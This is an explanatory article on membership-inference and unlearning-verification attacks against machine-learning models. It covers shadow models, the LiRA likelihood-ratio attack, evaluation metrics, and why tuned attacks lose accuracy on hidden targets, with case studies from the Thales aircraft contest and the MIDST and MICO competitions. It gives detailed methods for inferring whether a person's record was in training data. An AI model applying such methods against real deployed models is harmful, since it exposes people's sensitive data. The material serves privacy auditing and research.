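# Why privacy attacks tuned on shadow models often fail on a hidden target model, and how to narrow the gap

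## Shadow models, target models and the two attacks

A developer trains a machine-learning model by running a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of training records, such as labelled photographs or hospital files. In a privacy attack, someone uses the finished model to learn about those records. In a membership attack, also known as membership inference, the attacker tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data. A model's owner can also make it unlearn records, which means changing the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on them. In a forgetting attack, the attacker tries to identify the unlearned records.

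Tuning either attack requires known answers to check against. An outsider has none for the target model, the one under attack or audit, because the attack is meant to find out which records that model was trained on. Attackers therefore usually train imitations of the target, called shadow models, on records they choose themselves. (A shadow model is one kind of surrogate, which is any model used in place of the target to develop an attack.) Attacks tuned this way often score much lower on the target. In *AI Friendly Hacker*, Héliou, Thouvenot and colleagues (2024) at the French company Thales report that accuracy fell from 66% on a held-out shadow model to 56% on the target. The transfer gap is the attack's score on the shadow models used for tuning minus its score on the target.

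### Why training leaves a trace

Training lowers a model's loss on the training records. The loss is a number that measures how far the model's output is from the right answer. A classifier outputs a probability for every possible label, and its loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct label. After training, the model therefore tends to have lower loss, and so higher confidence in the correct label, on the training records than on comparable records it wasn't trained on.

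A model overfits when its loss is much lower on training records than on fresh ones. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) measures this difference as the generalization error, the expected loss on fresh records minus the expected loss on training records, and shows that overfitting is sufficient for a membership attack to work. Accuracy figures can hide how large the difference is. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. The models labelled 99.94% of the training pictures and 93.63% of the test pictures correctly, but their average loss was 71 times as high on the test pictures (0.2272) as on the training pictures (0.0032).

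Overfitting only partly explains why models leak membership. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and Shmatikov (2016) attacked models that Google's and Amazon's cloud services had trained on the same shopping records. Both Google's model and one of Amazon's had near-perfect training accuracy, but the Amazon model overfitted more, with a test accuracy of 50% against Google's 66%. The Google model still leaked more. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) found pairs of models with identical gaps between training and test accuracy in which one model was 100 times as vulnerable as the other. Yeom and colleagues built a malicious training procedure whose models barely overfit but still reveal membership exactly.

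How easily an attack detects a record depends on the record as well as the model. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 deliberately mislabelled pictures to a training set and found them much easier to detect than ordinary ones, probably because a model is unlikely to assign high confidence to the label "truck" for a picture of a frog unless that picture, with that label, was in its training data.

### The two attacks and who runs them

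In the standard example of a membership attack, a hospital trains a model on the files of people with a certain disease, perhaps to work out drug doses. The attacker, who must already have a neighbour's file and be able to query the model, tests whether that file was in the training data. If it was, the attacker learns one new fact, that the neighbour has the disease.

When a customer asks an online shop to erase her purchase history, the shop may adjust its existing recommendation model instead of rebuilding it from scratch. In a forgetting attack, the attacker tries to work out from the model whose histories the shop removed. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey of the field, explains the motive: the records people want removed tend to be more sensitive than those that stay. In the threat model it describes, the attacker can query the model both before and after the change. Other versions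 of the attack use only the changed model.

*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) calls the removed records the forget set and the remaining ones the retain set. After unlearning, a record was either never used in training, used and then unlearned, or used and kept. Most unlearning studies only try to distinguish never-used records from unlearned ones, and Hayes and colleagues mostly do the same.

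A forgetting attack can also target whole categories. The Direction Générale de l'Armement, the French defence ministry's procurement agency, set both a membership task and a forgetting task in the contest that Thales entered. For the membership task, contestants had to sort 1,600 aircraft pictures into those used to train a model and those used to test it. *AI Friendly Hacker*, a conference abstract by Héliou, Morisse and colleagues (2024), describes the forgetting task. Contestants received an "export" model derived from a hidden "sovereign" one by replacing some sensitive aircraft families with new ones. They had to find which of a given set of families the sovereign model had been trained on.

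Privacy auditors run these attacks more often than hostile outsiders do, to measure how much a model leaks. Carlini and colleagues describe the membership attack as by far the most common auditing technique, largely because it requires no change to the training process. There is also a legal reason to audit. Bellet (2025), in slides on privacy auditing, cites an opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's data-protection authorities, to support the view that models trained on personal data are not in general anonymous. If so, someone has to assess the risk of releasing them.

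Owners run the attacks to check whether a deletion worked. The surest way to delete a record is to retrain the model without it, but this is often too expensive for a large model (Hayes and colleagues cite an estimate of over $100 million for training GPT-4). Most cheaper methods come without a guarantee, so owners count a deletion as successful if an attack cannot tell unlearned records from never-used ones. This inference is unreliable because, as Hayes and colleagues point out, a weak attack fails whether or not the deletion worked. *SMI* (2026) claims to prove that unlearned records occupy different positions in a model's internal feature space from records that were never there, so that passing a membership test systematically overstates forgetting.

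A model's owner has the training list and can tune an attack directly on the target. This gives a useful worst case, but it doesn't measure what an outsider could do. Jebreel and Sánchez object to audits that treat these two measurements as the same, because choosing a decision threshold on the target's labelled records gives the attack an advantage that no outsider has. To estimate an outsider's chances, an auditor has to tune the attack on shadow models, without using the target's labels.

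### The shadow-model procedure

Shokri and colleagues introduced the method for classifiers that an attacker can only query. It has five steps.

1. The attacker gathers records that resemble the target's training data but do not overlap with it. Shokri and colleagues also tried substitutes for real data. One was a noisy version of real records, another drew each feature at random according to its frequency in the population, and a third searched for artificial records that the target itself classifies with confidence.
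2. The attacker trains a number of shadow models, each on its own random selection of these records, and sets aside an equally large test set for each. Training should follow the target's recipe as closely as possible. If the target came from a cloud service, the attacker uses the same service.
3. The attacker queries every shadow model with its own training records and labels the outputs "in", then with its test records and labels those outputs "out".
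4. From these labelled outputs the attacker trains the attack model, a classifier that takes a vector of probabilities and predicts "in" or "out". Shokri and colleagues trained a separate one for each class, because outputs look different for different classes.
5. The attacker queries the target with the record in question and passes the output to the attack model.

Only the last step involves the target's treatment of the record. The earlier steps assume that similar models, trained in a similar way on similar data, behave alike. Shokri and colleagues supported this assumption with experiments rather than a proof. Using 20 shadow models, they attacked a Google-built model that sorted shoppers into 100 types. Of the records the attack flagged as members, 93.5% were members, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But the same procedure reached only 50.3% on a model that predicts from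 census data whether someone earns over $50,000 a year. That model had two classes and hardly overfitted, so there was little for the attack to detect.

Shokri and colleagues used between 20 and 100 shadow models, while *ML-Leaks* (Salem, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) used only one. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and is harder than CIFAR-10, the attack with one shadow model had a precision (the share of flagged records that are members) of 0.95 and a recall (the share of members flagged) of 0.95, compared with 0.95 and 0.94 with ten. One shadow model is enough here because the attack learns a single general rule from thousands of records, whereas fitting a separate rule to each record takes far more shadow models.

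### LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack

Hayes and colleagues distinguish population attacks, which apply the same rule to every record, from per-example attacks, which build a rule for each. The procedure above is a population attack. Its weakness is that it ignores differences in difficulty between records. A model may be 97% confident about both an easy picture it never trained on and an odd one it trained on many times, and a single cut-off would classify them the same way.

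The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues instead estimates what confidence to expect for a particular record with and without it in the training data. The attacker trains half of the shadow models on sets that include the record (the IN models) and half on sets that leave it out (the OUT models). To use the same shadow models for every record in a pool, the attacker can arrange the training sets so that each record is in half of them.

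For each model, the attacker takes $p$, the probability that the model gives to the record's correct label, and rescales it:

$$\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Raw confidences bunch up against 0 and 1. The rescaling spreads them out, so that 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9, and the rescaled values roughly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The attacker fits one such curve to the IN models, with mean $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and variance $\sigma^2_{\text{in}}$, and another to the OUT models, with mean $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and variance $\sigma^2_{\text{out}}$. Then the attacker queries the target, rescales its confidence in the same way, and divides the heights of the two curves at that point:

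$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}\big(\phi(p_{\text{target}});\ \mu_{\text{in}},\sigma^2_{\text{in}}\big)}{\mathcal{N}\big(\phi(p_{\text{target}});\ \mu_{\text{out}},\sigma^2_{\text{out}}\big)}$$

A ratio above 1 means the target's confidence fits the IN models better. The attacker labels the example a member when the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold.

The same confidence can be evidence for membership on one picture and against it on another, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the target is 97% confident about each of two pictures, which rescales to 3.48. The first picture is unusual, and the OUT models average 2 on it while the IN models average 4. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, so the ratio is about 2.6, which favours membership. The second picture is easy, with an OUT average of 5, an IN average of 5.5 and the same standard deviations. Its ratio is about 0.4,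 which is evidence against membership.

The ratio is based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which shows that no other test between two fully specified hypotheses catches more true cases at the same rate of false alarms. LiRA only approximates this ideal test, because it reduces a whole model to one confidence value and assumes that these values follow bell curves. In practice, fitting bell curves lets the attack target lower false-alarm rates than a method that only counts OUT models, which cannot go below one divided by the number of models, or about 0.4% for 256 models. In tests by Carlini and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a version that only compared each record's loss with a threshold set for that record caught 1.7% of members at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Adding rescaling raised this to 1.9%, and adding the fitted curves raised it to 5.6%. Also querying the target with shifted and mirrored copies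 of each picture raised it to 8.4%.

What has just been described is online LiRA. It is expensive, because the IN models must train on the very record in question, and so a new batch of records means new models. Offline LiRA uses OUT models only, which the attacker can train in advance. Without a second curve there is no ratio to compute, and the score becomes the probability that a model without the record would be no more confident than the target:

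$$\Lambda_{\text{offline}} = \Pr\big[Z \le \phi(p_{\text{target}})\big], \quad Z \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma^2_{\text{out}})$$

For the two pictures above this gives 0.93 and 0.06.

It is not clear how much weaker the offline attack is than the online one. Carlini and colleagues found that, with equal numbers of shadow models and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it caught at most a fifth fewer members. Jebreel and Sánchez found a much larger gap at the same rate. On their ordinary CIFAR-10 models, the online attack caught 10.3% of members and the offline attack 3.3%. On models that started from a pretrained network and used stronger measures against overfitting, the figures were 0.5% and 0.1%, the latter no better than guessing. They gave the online attack twice as many models per record, which may explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it.

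LiRA can also be adapted for forgetting attacks. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023) tentatively claims the first adaptation, and Hayes and colleagues developed a version called U-LiRA. Only the IN models change. Each is trained on the record and then put through the unlearning procedure, so the ratio compares "used and unlearned" with "never used". By 2026 there were many more such attacks, and *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses the same division into population and per-example attacks.

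### Accuracy, AUC and TPR at a fixed FPR

Accuracy is the share of records the attack classifies correctly, usually on a test set with equally many members and non-members, so guessing scores 50%. Yeom and colleagues instead report the membership advantage, which is the share of members caught minus the share of non-members wrongly flagged. On a balanced set, each measure determines the other, so an accuracy of 60% corresponds to an advantage of 0.20.

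AUC, short for area under the curve, is the chance that a random member gets a higher attack score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores and needs no threshold, so choosing a bad threshold lowers an attack's accuracy but not its AUC.

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members an attack catches, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members it wrongly flags. TPR at a fixed FPR, often 0.1% or 0.001%, measures the attack's performance on its most confident claims.

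Carlini and colleagues argue that only this last measure captures a privacy breach. They describe a hypothetical attack that identifies one person in a thousand with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. An attack that is right 50.05% of the time about anybody has the same accuracy, but only the first attack exposes anyone. Accuracy can also mislead for real attacks. A simple attack that flags every record with low loss had an accuracy of 60% on their CIFAR-10 model, but it was right only 48% of the time among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss. In their comparison on CIFAR-10, the attack of Shokri and colleagues and LiRA have fairly close accuracies of 59.6% and 63.8%, but at an FPR of 0.1% they catch 0.3% and 8.4% of members, respectively.

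The argument is convincing for anyone who wants to know whether a model endangers somebody, but measuring performance at low false-positive rates takes many records. The aircraft contest had only 800 non-members, so a single false alarm meant an FPR of 0.125%. Nobody could have measured a TPR at 0.1% with any confidence, so accuracy was a reasonable choice there. The transfer gap also depends on the measure, since an attack can keep its AUC on the target while its accuracy collapses.

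### Three parts of the transfer gap

Suppose an attacker has tried many variants of an attack on a set of shadow models, kept the best, and frozen it. Four scores of this frozen attack matter:

| Models on which the attack runs | Invented score | Drop from the row above | Name of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow models used for tuning | 0.70 | | |
| Fresh shadow models from the same recipe | 0.65 | 0.05 | selection optimism |
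| Average over many models trained like the target | 0.60 | 0.05 | mismatch |
| The one target | 0.58 | 0.02 | chance |

The transfer gap is the top score minus the bottom one, and the scores between them cancel out:

$$0.70 - 0.58 = (0.70-0.65) + (0.65-0.60) + (0.60-0.58) = 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.12$$

Selection optimism arises because the best of many variants owes part of its lead to luck. It happens to suit the quirks of these particular shadow models, and fresh ones have different quirks. Mismatch arises because the attacker had to guess how the target's owner trained it, and guessed partly wrong. The rest is chance. Even if the attacker guesses the training recipe perfectly, the target is a single model with its own random starting point and its own selection of records, and the attack may do better or worse on it than on other models trained the same way. Any of the three can be negative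 in a given case, and a target that happens to be easy to attack can hide a bad mismatch.

This split has a precedent outside privacy research. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image benchmarks and saw accuracy fall by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. They divided the drop into an adaptivity gap (researchers had tuned models on the old test set), a distribution gap (the new pictures differed slightly from the old) and random sampling error. Nobody had kept a fresh sample from the original source, so they could not separate adaptivity from distribution for any single classifier and had to compare many. The classifiers' ranking hardly changed on the new test sets, so they concluded that the new pictures were harder and that years of tuning on the old ones had caused little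 of the drop.

An attacker with shadow models has an advantage here because they control the shadow recipe and need only computing time to produce a fresh sample. To measure selection optimism, they can train more shadow models, run the frozen attack on them, and subtract its score there from its score on the original shadow models. Selection optimism is the only one of the three that can be measured without the target's answers. Measuring mismatch would require models trained the way the target was, and an attacker who could produce those would already have used them as shadow models. Measuring chance would require the target's own score.

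The attacker can estimate how much chance usually affects the results from how much scores vary across models trained with the same recipe. Jebreel and Sánchez used each of 256 models as the target in turn. For online LiRA on CIFAR-10 models with good protection against overfitting, the AUC averaged 65.8% with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so it varied little between targets. The TPR averaged 2.7% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points at an FPR of 0.1%, and 0.25% with a standard deviation of 0.20 points, nearly as large as the average itself, at an FPR of 0.001%. A small test set adds further variation. With 1,600 records and a true accuracy of 60%, sampling alone gives a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the 0.02 attributed to chance in the invented example would not be unusual.

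## What happened when tuned attacks met hidden models

The fall from 66% to 56% that Héliou and colleagues report happened in the membership task of the French procurement agency's contest. Teams submitted answers from May to September 2023, ahead of the agency's conference on AI for defence (CAID) in Rennes that November. The target was the "export" model, a ResNet-50, which is a widely used 50-layer image-recognition network. Its builders had trained it on part of FGVC-Aircraft, a public collection of 10,200 aircraft photographs, but told contestants little about which part they had used or how they had set up the training. Contestants had the model's weights, so they could examine its internals as well as query it. They knew 800 of the 1,600 pictures in the task came from the training set. Each team could submit two sets of answers a month and saw its score on a leaderboard after each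 one.

### From 56% to 65% on the aircraft model

The Thales team's first entry used no shadow models. They labelled a picture "train" if the export model identified the aircraft correctly and "test" if it didn't. The entry scored 56%, and 10 of the contest's 39 submissions scored lower.

Even this crude leaderboard entry was enough to measure how much the hidden model overfitted. The rule's membership advantage equals the model's accuracy on the training pictures minus its accuracy on the test pictures, so an attack accuracy of 56% means that the model did 12 percentage points better on the training pictures. Anyone with the model could also count how many of the 1,600 pictures it labelled correctly, which must have been about 90%. Together, these numbers give an accuracy of 96% on the training pictures and 84% on the test pictures, the figures that Héliou and colleagues report.

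The team then trained shadow models on 101 different partitions of the data. They always kept one model back for testing and drew samples of 50 from the rest. For each picture and each sample, they fitted a logistic regression, a simple formula that turns measurements into a probability that the picture was in the training set. They then combined the regressions' predictions by vote. The vote was right 66% of the time on the held-back shadow model and 56% on the export model, where it did no better than the rule that needed no shadow models.

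With 1,600 pictures, the 95% confidence interval for an accuracy of 56% runs from 53.6% to 58.4%, so the attack beat guessing on the target but did worse there than on the held-back model. The interval accounts for chance in which pictures the organisers chose, but not in which model they trained.

Héliou and colleagues concluded that their shadow models were "bad witnesses" and planned to train new ones without augmentation, the common practice of showing a model randomly altered copies of its training pictures. They also planned to vary the optimizer (the rule that updates the model's weights), the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. They reasoned that a more varied set is more likely to include some models close to the target, and that an attack fitted to many kinds of model should generalise better. This would take more computing time.

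With the new shadow models, they switched to LiRA and replaced the rescaled confidence with the hinge loss, which depends on the gap between the correct label's score and the highest score among the other labels. Accuracy on the export model rose to 61%. Next they tried an attack that needs the model's weights to estimate how strongly each picture influences the model's output on other pictures of the same class. Pictures used in training should have more influence than pictures that weren't. A logistic regression on these influence scores, together with the model's outputs and hinge loss, reached 64%.

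The final entry combined the two attacks. Five classifiers took both attacks' predictions and confidence scores and decided by majority vote. The team fitted these classifiers on shadow models that it had not used to build or test either attack. This was sensible, because an attack's scores look more reliable than they are on models used to build it. The combination reached 65% and won the task.

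| Attack | Accuracy on the export model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| "Train" if the model is right, no shadow models | 56% | 53.6–58.4% |
| Voting regressions, original shadow models | 56% | 53.6–58.4% |
| LiRA, new shadow models | 61% | 58.6–63.4% |
| Influence scores | 64% | 61.6–66.4% |
| LiRA and influence scores combined | 65% | 62.7–67.3% |

The last step, from 64% to 65%, amounts to 16 pictures and could easily be luck. At 65% accuracy, the winning entry mislabelled about 560 of the 1,600 pictures, though Thales wrote in its press release, *French MoD challenge* (2023), that the team had "successfully determined which images had been used". The team also won the forgetting task, where its accuracy rose from 70% to 100%.

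### Why the ten-point drop has no single explanation

The team blamed a mismatch between the shadow models and the target, which is plausible. The pictures came from a public collection, so the shadow models could use the same kind of data as the target, but the team had to guess the training settings. The export model was also a modified version of the "sovereign" model. Shadow models trained in one go would not have gone through that modification, and Héliou and colleagues don't say whether their shadow models for the membership task did.

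Selection optimism may also have inflated the 66%. That score came from a model the regressions had not been fitted on, so it is a fairer estimate than a score on the tuning models. But it was the same model every time, and the more often a team checks one held-back model while adjusting an attack, the less reliable the score on that model becomes as an estimate for unseen models.

LiRA's result mostly rules out the explanation that the export model leaked too little. LiRA reached 61% using only the model's outputs, so those outputs contained information that the voting regressions had missed.

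The cause of the improvement is much harder to identify. The team changed both the shadow models and the attack between the 56% and 61% results. Running the old regressions on the new shadow models, and LiRA on the old ones, would have separated the two effects, but Héliou and colleagues report neither result. They also give no shadow-model scores for the later attacks. If LiRA scored 71% on a held-back shadow model, the transfer gap would still be ten points, and the team would merely have found a stronger attack. The case is good evidence that changing the shadow models and the attack can recover accuracy on a hidden target, but it doesn't establish that more varied training was the reason.

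The team could use the leaderboard to keep whatever did well on the target itself, but this can't explain much of the nine-point rise. At two submissions a month, a team had about ten attempts. If all ten had been equally good attacks with independent luck, the best would have scored about two points too high on average.

The attack may also have ranked the pictures well but used a threshold, set on the shadow models, that was wrong for the target. The team could have avoided this by labelling the 800 highest-scoring pictures "train". It is unclear whether the voting regressions were used this way, and without an AUC we can't tell how well the attack ranked the pictures.

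Finally, this was one target. To learn how often a tuned attack fails, one needs many hidden models, and two academic competitions provided them.

### MIDST: twenty hidden models and a scoreboard

The Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute, ran the MIDST challenge from December 2024 to February 2025. Entrants had to tell which records were used to train generators of synthetic data, the artificial records that a bank or hospital might release in place of real ones. The generators were diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise added to real records and then make new records by starting from noise alone.

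*MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's design. The organisers trained the generators on different samples of a public dataset from a Czech bank. Entrants received the generators in the two white-box tracks, and only their synthetic output in the two black-box tracks. Each pair had one track for a single table of transactions and one for several linked tables. For each type of generator, the organisers supplied 30 shadow models with their full training data. Entrants could test an attack on 20 development models and see its score on a live scoreboard, but the answers stayed hidden. The final ranking depended on attack scores for 20 further models, and nobody saw those scores until the competition closed.

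Each entry gave every record a confidence between 0 and 1 that it was a member. The scoring program pooled these confidences across all 20 models and used the true answers to find the threshold at which the attack wrongly flagged at most 10% of non-members. The score was the share of members above that threshold (the TPR at 10% FPR), so guessing would score about 10%.

A real attacker doesn't have those answers and has to set the threshold beforehand. If non-members score slightly higher on the target than on the shadow models, the attacker's real false-positive rate might be 20% instead of the intended 10%. The MIDST score would not change, because the program moves the threshold to compensate. The competition therefore tested whether an attack's ranking of records carries over to hidden models, but not whether a threshold set in advance does. Pooling made the test a little stricter, because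 all 20 models shared a threshold and an attack lost points if its scores shifted up on one model and down on another.

A team from Carnegie Mellon University won all four tracks. *Winning the MIDST Challenge* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team began with SecMI, one of the strongest attacks on image generators, and found it nearly useless on tables. A cruder method worked better. The team added a fixed pattern of random noise to a record and measured how badly the generator predicted that noise, expecting smaller errors on training records. This method identified up to 24.7% of members on the white-box single-table generators.

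But the result depended heavily on the noise pattern. When the team tried 1,000 patterns and kept the best one for each model, the figure rose to 36.3%. Wu and colleagues call this impractical in a real attack, because choosing a model's best pattern requires knowing the answers for that model. An evaluation that uses the answers to choose even a single setting can therefore overstate an attack's success, in this case by nearly 12 points.

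The team used 300 noise patterns instead of choosing one. They computed each record's error under every pattern at seven stages of the noising process, then trained a small neural network on the shadow models to predict membership from the resulting 2,100 numbers. This caught 44.8% of members, more than the best single pattern. They trained the network on 20 shadow models and chose its settings by its performance on 10 others, which shared no records with the 20. In the black-box tracks, where they had no access to the target generator, they trained their own on the target's synthetic output and measured the errors on that.

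Wu and colleagues published their development scores and Shafieinejad and colleagues the final ones:

| Track | Development models | Final models |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box, single table | 25% | 25% |
| Black-box, several tables | 23% | 23% |
| White-box, single table | 45% | 46% |
| White-box, several tables | 36% | 35% |

Wu and colleagues print the two white-box development scores the other way round, with 36% for the single table and 45% for several tables. This is almost certainly a slip, because their own detailed results (44.8% for the single table and 32.2% for several) and the official final scores both fit the order shown here. If the printed order were correct, the same attack would have gained ten points in one track and lost ten in the other.

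With that correction, no score moved by more than a point. Chance alone would produce differences of this size. If each model came with 200 challenge records, half of them members, a score would be based on 2,000 members and have a standard error of about one point.

*MIA-EPT* (German, Samira and colleagues, 2025), the runner-up in the multi-table black-box track, provides less precise evidence. Its attack trains models on the synthetic data to predict each column of a record from the other columns, since columns of training records should be easier to predict. A classifier fitted on shadow models then turns the prediction errors into a membership score. The paper reports up to 22.0% in its own tests and 20.0% in the competition. The 22.0% is the best result across three types of generator, so part of the two-point difference comes from comparing a maximum with a single score.

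These figures show that an attack tuned on shadow models can work just as well on hidden ones. MIDST made that likely because the organisers supplied both sets of models and entrants knew how they had been trained, which left little room for mismatch. Selection optimism was still a risk, because 71 participants made over 700 submissions to a live scoreboard. The winning entry shows no sign of it, perhaps because the team had validated on separate models throughout. But winners are a biased sample, since an attack that does well on the scoreboard and much worse on the final models doesn't win, and its designers have little reason to write about it. Development scores for all the entries would show how common such drops were.

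### MICO: the same idea with more models

MIDST followed the pattern of MICO, a competition that Microsoft ran from November 2022 to January 2023. MICO had three main tracks, on classifiers of pictures (CIFAR-10), shopping records (Purchase-100) and short texts (SST-2). In each track, the organisers trained the models in the ordinary way for one scenario and with differential privacy for two others. Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the model, usually by clipping each record's contribution and adding noise during training. Lower values of its parameter ε give stronger protection, and Microsoft used 10 and 4. A fourth track reused the strictest setting and revealed all of the hidden models' training data except the challenge records.

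According to Microsoft's *Announcing the Winners of the MICO Competition* (2023), each scenario had 100 shadow models with known training data, 50 development models for the live leaderboard and 50 test models for the final ranking. Every hidden model came with 200 challenge records, half of them members, as Microsoft's call for entries (2022) had specified. The score was again the TPR at an FPR of 10%.

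Entrants submitted predictions for the development and test models together. CodaLab's *MICO* (2022), the competition page for the CIFAR-10 track, explains that the live board showed only the development score and that the same submissions moved automatically to the final scoring. This setup is almost ideal for measuring selection optimism, because each entry has one score that its designers could tune against and another that they couldn't see. With 50 models in each group, random variation would also largely average out. But Microsoft's announcement names the winners without giving their scores on either group, so MICO provides no figure for how much scores dropped from the development models to the test models.

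The ranking still shows which attacks worked on the hidden models. An anonymous entrant won all four tracks with an adaptation of LiRA that used only the supplied shadow models and the hidden models' output probabilities. It won the fourth track without using the extra training data. None of the winners trained further shadow models, although the organisers' 2,400 models had taken only about 600 GPU hours to train. By comparison, the 450 models in Vector Institute's *Announcing the Winners of the MIDST Challenge* (2025) took about 1,500 hours.

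Two runners-up published accounts that show how an attack's best settings depend on the models at hand. Gupta and Gulati, who came second on the shopping records, rebuilt LiRA from the original paper and describe the results in *Microsoft Membership Inference Competition*. Most of the paper's refinements didn't help them. Rescaling the confidences made no difference, and using IN models alongside the OUT models made the attack worse. They attributed this to having only about 20 OUT models per record, whereas the original work had used 256 shadow models. A standard deviation estimated from 20 values is typically off by about 16%, and an attack that relies on the tail of the fitted curve is very sensitive to that error. Sharing one variance estimate across all of a model's challenge records did help, as the LiRA paper had suggested it would when there are few shadow models. Querying with altered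 copies of each record didn't help, which Gupta and Gulati expected because the organisers had trained the models without augmentation.

Suri came second on CIFAR-10 with a very different attack. His *My submission to the MICO Challenge* describes feeding about two dozen measurements of each record to software that automatically selects and tunes a classifier. The measurements included a LiRA-style confidence score, the size of the gradient (the change that one more training step on the record would make to the model) and how much the loss changes when noise is added to the picture. The same approach finished fourth on the shopping records.

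Suri also fitted a separate classifier for each privacy scenario and tested how much each one relied on each measurement. The most useful measurement was a gradient size with ordinary training, the LiRA-style score with mild differential privacy, and the response to noise with strong differential privacy. These importance scores are only a rough guide because they come largely from data that the classifiers had trained on. Still, all three scenarios used the same pictures and differed only in the training method. An attacker who tuned on ordinary models and then attacked a target trained with strong differential privacy would rely on the wrong measurements, even with a good classifier.

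Neither MIDST nor MICO put entrants in that position, because their shadow models matched the hidden ones. Poisoned Chalice, a newer competition on language models trained on code, does test transfer to a different model. Entrants tune their attacks on supplied development models, but their final score comes only from a model and a dataset they have never seen. They know little about the hidden model except that it has fewer than 7 billion parameters and runs in a particular software library. The final score is an AUC, so this competition also doesn't test the choice of threshold.

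## Building shadow models that behave like the target

Outside competitions such as MIDST and MICO, an attacker has to build the shadow models. This means choosing the data, the classes, the architecture (the layout of the network's layers), the training settings and the number of models. The target's owner rarely discloses the corresponding details of the target, and some wrong guesses weaken the attack far more than others. Replacing one common image network with another sometimes makes hardly any difference, but leaving a single class out of the shadow training data can make LiRA almost useless on that class.

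### The domain adaptation bound

In *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved a limit on how much accuracy a rule can lose when someone fits it on one kind of data and applies it to another. For a membership attack, the first domain, $S$, consists of outputs from the shadow models, which the attacker can label "in" or "out". The second, $T$, consists of outputs from the target, which the attacker can't label. Let $h$ be an attack rule from some family $\mathcal{H}$, such as all single thresholds on confidence, and let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ be its error rates in the two domains. Then

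$$\varepsilon_T(h)\ \le\ \varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T)+\lambda$$

In words, the error on the target is at most the error on the shadow models, plus a term for how different the two sets of outputs look, plus a term for how badly any single rule must do on both. The last two terms are defined as

$$d(S,T)=2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\Big|\Pr_S[h\neq h']-\Pr_T[h\neq h']\Big|,\qquad \lambda=\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\big[\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_T(h)\big]$$

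The distance $d$ is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in the family, between how often the two rules disagree on shadow outputs and how often they disagree on target outputs. An attacker can estimate it because it doesn't involve membership labels. The term $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error on shadow and target outputs that any single rule achieves. It grows when, for instance, the same confidence indicates membership on the shadow models and non-membership on the target.

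Matching the target's outputs is not enough on its own. Suppose the target's rescaled confidences average 5 on members and 3 on non-members, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. With equal numbers of both, the combined scores have a mean of 4 and a variance of 2. A shadow model that doesn't overfit at all could have that same mean and variance on members and non-members alike. Its overall scores would look much the same as the target's, but an attacker who tuned on it would learn nothing about membership.

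The bound rarely gives a usable number, though. Computing $\lambda$ requires the target's membership labels, and $\lambda$ is large for most membership attacks even without any mismatch, because no rule is very accurate. If the best rule gets 35% of records wrong in each domain, which was the error rate of the winning entry on the aircraft model, then $\lambda$ is at least 0.70 and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is at least 0.35. The bound on the target error rate is then at least 1.05, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

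The bound also applies to the overall error rate, which can barely change even when an attack gets much worse at low false-positive rates. If a mismatch pushes another 1% of non-members above the attack's threshold, accuracy on a balanced set falls by half a percentage point, but a false-positive rate of 0.1% rises to 1.1%. Only experiments can show how much a given mismatch weakens the attack.

### What each mismatch costs

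Most experiments let the attacker draw data from the same source as the target's owner. In *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) instead trained the target on part of CIFAR-10 and the shadow models on the ImageNet pictures in CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes. Their proxy attack trains its shadow models in advance, as offline LiRA does, and estimates the missing IN curve from similar records that the shadow models did train on. The attack performed noticeably worse with the ImageNet pictures, especially in TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. Du and colleagues attribute the drop to the fact that even the most similar records in the attacker's data were no longer very similar to the records under attack.

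Even when the attacker's data come from the right source, the attack's success depends on whether they include the records under test. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (Du, Chen and colleagues) tested LiRA under both conditions. At an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA identified 18.0% of CIFAR-100 members when the attacker could train on the records under test and 2.7% when the attacker's data shared no records with them. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 2.6% and 0.9%. Some of this loss comes from having no IN models, so it doesn't measure data mismatch alone. Still, an auditor estimating what an outsider could do shouldn't rely on experiments with overlapping data.

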